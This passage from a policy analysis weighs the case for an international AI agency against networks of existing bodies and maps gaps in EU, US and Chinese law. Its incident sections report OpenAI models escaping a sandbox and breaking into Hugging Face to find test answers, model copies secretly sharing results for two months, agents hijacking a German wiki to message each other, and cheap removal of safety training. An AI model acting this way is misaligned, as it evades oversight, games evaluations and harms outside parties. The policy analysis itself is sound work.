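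If the Commission waited for its 2029 review, and a new law then took three years, as the AI Act did, an AI agency might not be fully operational until about 2036. This assumes it would take about four years to set up, as is expected for AMLA, which was created in June 2024. Zenner and Koomen's plan is meant to avoid that wait, but it also needs governments to agree. Ireland, which hosts many American platforms, and Germany, which guards the powers of its federal states, have resisted similar ideas. There is also some support. Ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025.

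Stahl and colleagues take the risk of duplication seriously and ask for a full impact assessment before anyone creates an agency. Zenner and Koomen count 315 bodies at EU level alone that have a role in applying EU digital law. They answer the concern about duplication by proposing an agency that would combine existing enforcement teams. Companies would still have to deal with the Commission over classification and with national authorities over many uses of AI, so the agency would reduce the overlap but not end it.

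Bruegel's main objection is that the Commission would lose expertise it needs for writing rules. It recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act, because AI and the law on it are changing too fast. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by the time their proposed agency starts. The Omnibus also left the frontier rules unchanged, so the law is more stable there than in the high-risk part, even if the models are still changing. On the benefits of keeping everyone in one institution, Zenner and Koomen say that the AI Office and the platform teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes even though both belong to the Commission.

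In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prefer to split the work between a Commission department and one or more agencies. The Commission would keep enough staff to write rules and negotiate abroad, while an agency could test models and investigate companies. But both would need experts on frontier models, who are already scarce at the AI Office. Moving them during the first investigations could slow enforcement, which the agency is meant to strengthen.

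## The case against a new international agency

Some opponents of a new international agency want governments to cooperate more on AI but think a network of existing bodies would achieve this better than one central organisation. Others reject international regulation altogether. The US administration takes this view, even though it has started to review frontier models at home.

### A network of networks

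In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for building on what exists and call attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature". They write for two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels.

One argument against a new agency is that nobody knows enough about AI yet to write it a lasting mandate. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and other companies can change its abilities by training it further. AI also raises many separate problems, from biased software to weapons, and each needs different experts and a different group of countries. Limits on military AI are impossible without the United States and China, but the two trust each other so little that a body including both would have to accept weaker terms than a group of allies could agree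 on.

Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, which has no central governing body. Several organisations, including ICANN, manage its addresses and technical standards, and if one cable fails, data takes another route. Governments could handle AI policy in a similar way, moving a project to another forum when the first one stalls.

Opponents' best example of countries cooperating on AI without a treaty starts with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2016 Japan proposed that G7 ministers study AI. The OECD took over the work, and its 2019 recommendation became the basis for a declaration by the G20, which includes China and India. In 2023 Japan chaired the G7 again and launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced models. Another 49 governments joined a group supporting the process, bringing the total to 56, and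 the OECD built a system for companies to report how they follow the code.

This is a good record of spreading texts, but all of those texts were voluntary. Having many bodies to turn to helps when any of them could do the job, but much less when none has the necessary power. If a developer refuses to let the British institute test its model, Britain gains nothing by taking the matter to the OECD, which cannot compel the company either.

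Kerry and colleagues accept that the internet is also a warning, because its networks spread harmful content and engineers had to add security later. They wrote in February 2025, well before AI agents broke out of their test environments. Meta and Microsoft fund both Brookings and the Brussels think tank, which Google also funds. Kerry and colleagues say that donors did not influence their conclusions.

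### What the existing bodies can do

The international network of AI safety institutes, which governments announced in November 2024, comes closest to technical oversight. Its members, including the American and British institutes and the EU's AI Office, can develop and try out common test methods together. If they learn to trust each other's results, a company will not have to repeat the same test in every country.

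Most institutes can test a model only if the developer agrees. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The EU's AI Office, however, can demand access to models on the EU market. China has its own network of universities and research institutes but does not belong to the international network.

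*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces two new UN bodies to a report by a group of advisers to Secretary-General Guterres. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented its preliminary report in July 2026. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That is a reasonable way to stay credible, but the panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Somebody else therefore has to decide what to do while the evidence is still uncertain.

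The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments could discuss such decisions. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue's mandate is to exchange best practices, share experiences and build common approaches. The first session, held in Geneva the same month, had more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). Many poorer countries had never had a real chance to influence AI governance before. But in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first.

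Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a secure future. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless the General Assembly extends it. Guterres, their main champion, is also about to leave office. On 24 November he told the Security Council that governments should use both bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate risks, and then work towards a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one expert suggested that the UN take the more modest role of coordinating existing institutions.

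The OECD is good at definitions and reporting. It has a common set of categories for AI incidents, and it updated the Hiroshima reporting system in May 2026. However, reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect companies. The G7 can act faster because it has few members, but its attention shifts. France invited the heads of several AI companies to the June summit, where leaders discussed sharing information on incidents and agreed on measures to protect children online. The summit's final texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 launched three years earlier.

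If another company's agents hacked an outside firm, as OpenAI's did in July, the OECD could classify the incident and the institutes could compare tests of similar models. The scientific panel could discuss it in its next report, and governments could raise it in New York. But none of these bodies could order the company to hand over its records. The AI Office could if the AI Act covered the incident, and national authorities could if their laws allowed it.

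### What happened to other central bodies

The history of other international organisations lends support to the network view. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined what happened in trade, the environment, health and labour when governments put a subject under one organisation or spread it across several. They found drawbacks to both approaches, and they had not started out opposed to an agency.

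A central body is usually slow to set up. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then needed another eight to bring it into force. Trade talks became slower as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Such talks also tend to be slower when a few states hold most of the technology and companies know much more about it than governments do, as is the case with AI.

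This is a strong objection to any agency that needs a new treaty. It applies less to Bayer's organisation, which could begin with contracts, or to the soft-law body that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed. Supporters of a treaty can cite how quickly states agreed on the nuclear accident convention after Chernobyl, but that convention requires governments to share information, and an inspectorate would require far more.

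A central body can also be brittle. The features that make it stable can stop it from adapting. In the 1990s, for example, the International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming how it makes rules and who can take part. A weak organisation may also do harm by making it harder to create a better one. If an AI agency failed publicly, governments might be reluctant to try again. In a network, many bodies would have to fail at the same time to do comparable damage.

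Cihon and colleagues treat the World Trade Organization as the great success of centralisation. Its rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking them. But the WTO could no longer hear appeals by the time their paper appeared in 2020, so it also shows that a powerful central institution can be brittle.

Good design can make an agency less brittle. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation, rules that expire unless members renew them, and a structure that lets members add new parts later. An AI agency could have all of these, so brittleness is mainly a reason to reject badly designed agencies.

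The risk of capture is harder to assess. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Lobbyists find it cheaper to influence one organisation than ten, but a large company can afford to send people to all ten, while a small charity or a poor country may manage only two. Powerful interests may therefore find a network of organisations easier to capture, and this may go unnoticed because there is no single takeover to report. Both a single agency and a network need to publish their decisions and limit who may vote.

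The hardest problem to avoid is weak obligations, because it is difficult to get many countries to accept strict ones. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, negotiators left out most binding obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice, even though the other countries had accepted weaker rules to secure its membership. Any AI agency would face the same trade-off between serious inspections and the membership of every major power.

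Trager and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Supporters of a network would let each government join the parts it chooses. Some scholars think this worked for climate policy in the 2000s, when an American-led partnership in Asia and the Pacific obtained voluntary promises from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Those promises were better than nothing, but nobody could enforce them.

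### What a fragmented system costs

Having many separate bodies also causes problems, because their rules can conflict. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace the worst chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are safe for ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental agreement promoted gases that another aimed to reduce. Governments took almost thirty years to correct this. AI bodies could make a similar mistake if, for example, a transparency standard required companies to publish details that a security standard required them to keep secret.

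Governments can also "forum shop" by taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade body where developing countries had more influence, and eventually into the WTO. Smaller states and campaigners, frustrated with slow UN talks, created a separate process that produced the 1997 treaty banning landmines. Forum shopping can therefore produce stricter rules as well as weaker ones, but Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful cases.

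China is building the World AI Cooperation Organisation, while the United States prefers groups such as Pax Silica, its partnership on chips and other AI supplies, which the EU joined in June. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which some experts worried that the two would split countries into rival camps.

NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) says that fragmented AI governance leads to unequal benefits, disputes over who controls the infrastructure, and incompatible rules that create uncertainty and erode trust. It recommends a common roadmap to bring existing efforts together. Supporters of an agency could cite the same problems to argue for a central body, but a network following such a roadmap could also try to address them.

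Brookings now describes AI governance as "increasingly fragmented" in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether the various bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own initiative. Since 2020 the G7, the OECD and the safety institutes have coordinated fairly well but have done much less to fill gaps. None of them has acquired the power to inspect a developer or make anyone comply, although AI has advanced greatly.

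### Why the US administration objects

Supporters of a network would welcome stronger international bodies, but the Trump administration would not. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, it rejected any central international authority over AI and argued that countries should keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has given the fullest statement of the US government's case against global AI governance. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracies and central control would hold back adoption, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the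 AI economy. He also warned that safety could become a pretext for "tyrannical control". In his view, AI policy has to be local because countries have different needs, and international efforts are either symbolic or take away countries' self-determination.

Kratsios accepted some regulation. He said that rules protecting the public are necessary for trust and that he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses. The administration also signs international statements when they are non-binding. At the same summit, it joined 91 countries and organisations in the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which promotes entrepreneurship and secure supply chains.

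The US government has become more interested in testing at home. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements that the American institute signed in May as a sharp change from the earlier policy of innovation without guardrails. Trump held back an executive order that month over worries about regulation (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). He signed one on 2 June.

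The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The order covers cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous only because of the information it can provide about pathogens would not qualify.

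Officials agreed on the details of the White House's AI testing scheme with the leading companies in August but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they were still secret in September, so foreign governments cannot tell how strict the scheme is.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump. "Super intelligence" in its title simply means AI, the term Trump prefers, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes four layers of control:

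1. Each company sets up internal controls and monitoring, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
3. Independent outside reviewers assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board checks that the company has dealt with every problem found.

The companies also promised to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

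The accord's aims include safety protocols and independent evaluators, which 20 countries had also asked for eight days earlier in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The administration disagrees with those countries largely about who should set the rules and whether anyone can enforce them.

The argument from self-determination is strongest against a supranational agency, which could bind a government that had voted against a decision. It is weaker against jurisdictional certification, though import bans would still put pressure on countries that never joined. It is very weak against voluntary standards or an exchange of incident reports. Advocates of an agency reply that without one, a country has less control than it seems to, because its own laws cannot stop another country's companies from building a dangerous model.

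### Slower innovation

An agency could slow AI down by making companies wait. Developers replace their models every few months, so if a model stays at the frontier for four months, a one-month review before release would take up a quarter of that time. Hospitals, businesses and scientists would also have to wait for models that might help them. And a mistaken rule would do more damage if it applied everywhere, because people could not see what they were missing by looking at a country with a different rule.

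How much this matters depends on what the agency does. A scientific panel or a warning system for incidents need not delay any release. Testing may cause some delay, and mandatory approval would cause the most. In Belfield's plan, national governments would eventually have to approve both training and release, so the objection applies in full, but only to a handful of companies. Trager and colleagues would have the organisation set minimum standards and leave each state some discretion in how to meet them.

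The US government's voluntary scheme also allows for 30 days of access, which suggests that a month is not an absurd length of time to examine a frontier model. A compulsory international review could still do harm, however, because companies could not refuse it.

Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world failed to develop fully for decades out of fear. The comparison is awkward for people who want an IAEA for AI, although the IAEA does not license power stations and has promoted nuclear energy from the start. National politics did more to hold nuclear power back, often after an accident. Italians voted against it the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Supporters of an agency can reasonably say that a serious AI accident might slow innovation more than inspections would.

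### Protection for the leading companies

Rules can help large companies because much of the cost of compliance is the same for everyone. If safety tests and paperwork cost €20 million a year, a developer with revenue of €20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a rival with revenue of €40 million would spend half. The large company might support the rules for this reason.

The usual proposal for sparing small developers the burden of testing is a compute threshold, which works only if it rises as training runs grow. Even then, a new company that wants to build a frontier model would have to pay for the tests before it had many customers. An agency could offer such companies free testing, though someone would have to fund it.

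Some designs are riskier than others. Belfield's chip agreement would bar companies in uncertified countries from buying the best chips, however careful those companies were. Bayer's proposal to give companies formal seats would also favour the biggest ones. An agency that only checks governments would deal less directly with companies, but national regulators would still have to impose the costs.

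Leaving AI to national governments does not solve the problem either. When the White House agreed its testing scheme with the major companies in August, smaller laboratories were unhappy that they could not see the rules, according to the headline of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The six companies that meet to develop industry standards under the September accord are among the largest in the business. A public agency could be fairer to newcomers if its procedures were open, but nothing guarantees that they would be.

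### Concentration of power

An agency that could decide who may build the most capable AI would be very powerful. Voters could not remove its leaders, and a state that gained control of it could block its rivals while exempting itself. Its staff might also learn how the most dangerous models work. Kratsios's phrase "tyrannical control" describes a real danger if an organisation controls the supply of chips or owns the only frontier model, though it sounds exaggerated for a body that publishes test methods.

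Advocates answer that AI is already highly concentrated. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Guterres told the Security Council in November that most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures. These states may also be unable to rely on access to the technologies. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many members of Pax Silica wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

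This is a good reply to the claim that power would be widely shared without an agency, but it does not prove that an agency would spread power more evenly. If the strongest states could ignore the agency's decisions while everyone else had to obey, the gap in power between them would grow. That would be especially likely under a chip agreement, because the countries that make the chips would also decide what happens to those that fail certification.

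The mixed board that Trager and colleagues propose would reduce the danger, and their organisation would not own models or chips. Member states could still misuse certification to keep out a competitor, so a country that lost its certificate would need an independent body to appeal to.

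## Which risks do existing laws leave uncovered?

The case for an international agency depends on present laws missing something important that governments cannot fix separately. An alleged gap supports that case only if the law fails to cover the risk, the risk has appeared in practice or plausibly will, and neither an amendment nor an agreement between regulators would deal with it. Several events of 2026 provide a way to check alleged gaps against these conditions, because they happened at the edge of what European and American laws cover.

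### Military and national-security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to insurers and to a defence ministry must therefore still evaluate and secure it, but the Act does not govern what the ministry does with it.

An ordinary amendment could not remove this exclusion. As the Elcano Royal Institute explains, defence and national security are matters for the member states, and the EU has only the powers that its treaties give it. The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes national defence.

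The boundary between civilian and military AI is blurred in practice. About 200 organisations have joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives vetted users its Mythos models to find weaknesses in their own software. NATO is one of them, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Governments publish little about accidents with military AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the exclusion of military AI has allowed.

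Military AI is probably the widest gap in the law, but this gap is a weak argument for the agencies proposed so far. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues, for example, covers only civilian AI, so it would not narrow the gap.

### Models that only their developer uses

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption spares universities and start-ups a lot of paperwork for experiments that may never become products. But a large company can also spend months internally using a model more capable than anything on sale, and it is unclear which rules apply during that time.

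*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways of reading the Act so that it covers a model used only inside a company. According to a summary by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the paper argues that the exemption ends once a company releases a system, even if only to its own staff, or once someone uses the system's output in the EU. No court has settled the question, and the Act's preamble gives some support to both sides. It exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

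The July incident at OpenAI fell into this grey area. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had closed off the test environment from the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. They took no customer data, according to the OECD incident database entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

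Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. OpenAI's monitoring had failed much earlier. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reports from a talk by OpenAI staff that copies of the models had been sharing results through an internal software tool for about two months before an unrelated outage led the company to notice.

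Küsters, of the German think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, which applies to providers of models on the market. But one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, so OpenAI arguably had the duty for that one. Even then, the Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that Hugging Face stopped quickly may not qualify. OpenAI notified the Commission anyway, but a less cooperative company might not have.

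This gap exists in law, or at least may exist, and it has already appeared in practice. The EU could close it without an international body by requiring every company that sells frontier models in Europe to report serious incidents from earlier testing, wherever the testing took place. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test flights and ordinary ones. He thinks that new guidance or a change to the Code of Practice might be enough. That would help with companies that want to comply, but guidance cannot override Article 2(8), so a duty that the Commission could enforce with fines would probably need an amendment.

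### What American and Chinese laws add

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models or report incidents. The White House's testing scheme and its September accord are voluntary. Some states have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York and Illinois define such incidents the same way.

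The definition is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that three of its four categories require actual harm. One of these three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category applies only if a model deceives its developer to escape control, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

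Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July incident qualifies, mainly because of the last condition. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the wording, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. Under either reading, a developer would often have to investigate an incident before knowing whether it had to be reported. The report itself needs little more than a date and a short summary.

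However, California requires more of developers who use their own models internally than EU law clearly does. Those with revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from this use. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict whom the state may share such information with. They find this confusing because the federal government would take the lead if the danger concerned national security.

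China's main binding rules on generative AI, the interim measures of August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

The EU, California and China regulate very different things once a model is on sale, and all three know least about a model before it goes on sale. Each could change its own law, but a government may hesitate to burden its developers if it cannot see whether its rivals are doing the same. Supporters of inspection want to solve this assurance problem.

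### One model from the laboratory to the market

Suppose a Californian company called Norvane trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is thirty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and three times the 10^26 FLOP at which California's law applies.

For the first four months, only Norvane's engineers use the model, to write software and help design its successor. If Norvane plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, it is not a "provider" under the Act and does not have to notify the Commission. It is disputed whether Norvane already has to evaluate and secure the model while using it only internally. California receives a summary of Norvane's internal risk assessments, and the American testing institute may see the model if Norvane agrees. Other governments have no right to know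 that the model exists.

Norvane then gives the model to forty selected companies to look for flaws in their software. At this point, Californian law requires Norvane to publish a report about the model. If all forty companies are American and use the model only in the United States, the EU duties do not begin. If one is a bank in Frankfurt, Norvane has put the model on the EU market, even if the bank pays nothing, because the Act also counts free supply in the course of business. Norvane must then meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, and the AI Office can demand access. A partner that receives the model only to test it would be a harder case. Norvane's choice of partners therefore largely determines when European law starts to apply.

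Three months later, Norvane starts selling the model in the EU. By now it must have notified the Commission, and if it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The Commission adds the model to its public list. European law works best at this stage, but seven months have passed since training ended, and Norvane's engineers may already be using a stronger model.

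If Norvane were a Chinese company with no business in California, the Californian duties would not apply either. The Chinese government might learn of the model informally, but foreign governments would have no legal way to find out about it until Norvane offered it abroad.

### Late access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models went through something like Norvane's second stage. The company announced the first one in April 2026 and limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The Next Web reported in June that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but that no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups had asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

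Anthropic offered access soon afterwards, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). ENISA still did not have the newer version, Mythos 5.1, and, according to Techzine's source, neither did the British institute.

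AI developers can give EU agencies access to new models quickly. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The law may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in May that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would make sure to receive access to Mythos if needed. ENISA got access five weeks after those powers took effect, but through a voluntary agreement, and the Commission has not said whether the threat of using them helped. The Commission's position was arguably weaker than the spokesman suggested. Techzine reports that from the end of June only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, so Anthropic could have argued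 that the model was not on the EU market.

A common agency could negotiate early access for all its members, which would help countries with less influence than the EU. But the EU can deal with much of this problem through agreements with developers. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a plan for access to advanced models and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. That should remove at least one cause of delay.

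### A halt ordered from Washington

In June Europeans lost access to a model they were already using. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

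The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the technique it had seen found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

The Commission's spokesman called the risks a shared challenge and said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Virkkunen wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, but the Finnish MEP Aura Salla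 thought Europe was better off without such risky models.

The practical damage was limited. Late in June the US commerce secretary let "trusted cyber defenders" use Mythos 5 again (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*), and on 30 June the government lifted the restrictions. In the meantime most European users could switch to other models. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that switching worked because European administrations and infrastructure do not yet rely heavily on American models.

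Under the AI Act, the Commission can take a model off the European market but cannot keep one there. The Act also gives the EU no right to see another government's evidence. If the weakness in Fable was as serious as American officials thought, European users had been exposed to it too, and European regulators needed the details.

An agency would not stop such orders unless the United States agreed to limit its own export controls, which looks unlikely. It could examine a reported weakness and tell all members what it found, as could a group of national institutes if the United States were willing to share the evidence. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea align their testing and incident monitoring, and use their position in the chip supply chain as leverage. This would improve their chances of being consulted but would not give them a veto.

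### Models outside the EU market and models anyone can download

A company outside the EU can train a frontier model, sell it only in its home country and have no obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Act covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but this does little to protect a European hospital if a criminal in another country uses the model to attack it. The EU could pass a broader law, but it would struggle to investigate or fine a company with no business in Europe.

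The company's home government could regulate it, and the EU would then have to rely on what that government reported. This might be good enough between allies but probably not between rivals, where a common inspectorate would provide a check that the EU cannot create by itself. The danger is still mostly hypothetical, because the leading American developers want European customers, but more companies may be able to build such models in future.

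Withdrawing a downloadable model from the EU market does little to keep it out of Europe. A developer can exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did for the multimodal Llama 4 models in 2025, but copies still circulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. A private person who downloads the model has no such duties, because the AI Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. The Elcano Institute accepts that policing individuals would require mass surveillance, but thinks the threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent when AI makes crime easier.

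People who modify a downloaded model also face few rules. Under the one-third rule for adapted models, they could use up to 10^26 FLOP to modify a model like Norvane's before they counted as providers of a new model. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Downloadable models also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to respond to an attack by OpenAI's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). But according to AI Frontiers, open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, anyone may soon be able to download models with abilities that only vetted partners can use today.

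Neither the EU nor an international agency could recall copies of a model after its release, so any check has to come before release, in the country where the developer works. The EU could keep a dangerous model off its own market, but it could not stop a release in China or the United States. That would require a standard that both countries accepted. Unless they trusted each other's tests, someone would also have to check that both were applying it.

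### Incidents that one government learns of first

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it over two months, partly to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it. The company also sent a report to the Commission, which would not say when OpenAI sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

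The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents: five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reports. The EU could close this gap on its own by requiring companies to report unexpected behaviour that reveals a safety failure, even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar test for American laws, under which companies would submit regular summaries of most cases and urgent reports of only the worst. But a reporting duty doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident.

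Cybersecurity laws cover part of the problem by requiring victims to report attacks. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, companies in many sectors must warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, and China introduced a similar duty in November 2025, with deadlines of a few hours. However, a victim can usually describe only the attack, not what caused it. In July, Hugging Face could report that an AI agent had broken in, but only OpenAI knew the cause.

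Governments also have to pass on what they learn. The OECD's public incident monitor relies on public reports, so it misses incidents that are kept secret. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this route. It needs no international agency, but it does not oblige foreign governments to give the EU anything in return. The EU could make such exchanges a condition of its agreements with friendly governments. Arranging the same with China, or between China and the United States, would be much harder.

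### Which gaps need a common body?

The table sorts the gaps by the least demanding step that could largely close each one. Some gaps would need several steps, and a common body could also help with gaps that governments can close in simpler ways.

| What could close it | Gap | Evidence so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendment | Incidents during testing before release | The July attack on Hugging Face | Companies may not notice incidents |
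| EU amendment | Unclear duties for models used only inside a company that sells in the EU | The same incident | Companies without EU business stay outside the law |
| EU amendment | Unintended behaviour that causes no measurable harm | The German wiki | Defining what is worth reporting |
| Cooperation | Late access for European testers | Mythos 5 | Secure facilities and consent from Washington |
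| Cooperation | Sudden loss of access to foreign models | The June halt | The United States would have to limit its own powers |
| Cooperation | Incident information that stays in one country | American evidence about Fable 5 | Confidentiality, and trust between governments |
| Common body | Frontier models that rival states develop and never offer in the EU | Mostly hypothetical | Rivals would have to admit inspectors |
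| Common body | Release of dangerous downloadable models | Safeguards are cheap to remove, but no catastrophe has followed | One country outside the agreement could release a model to everyone |
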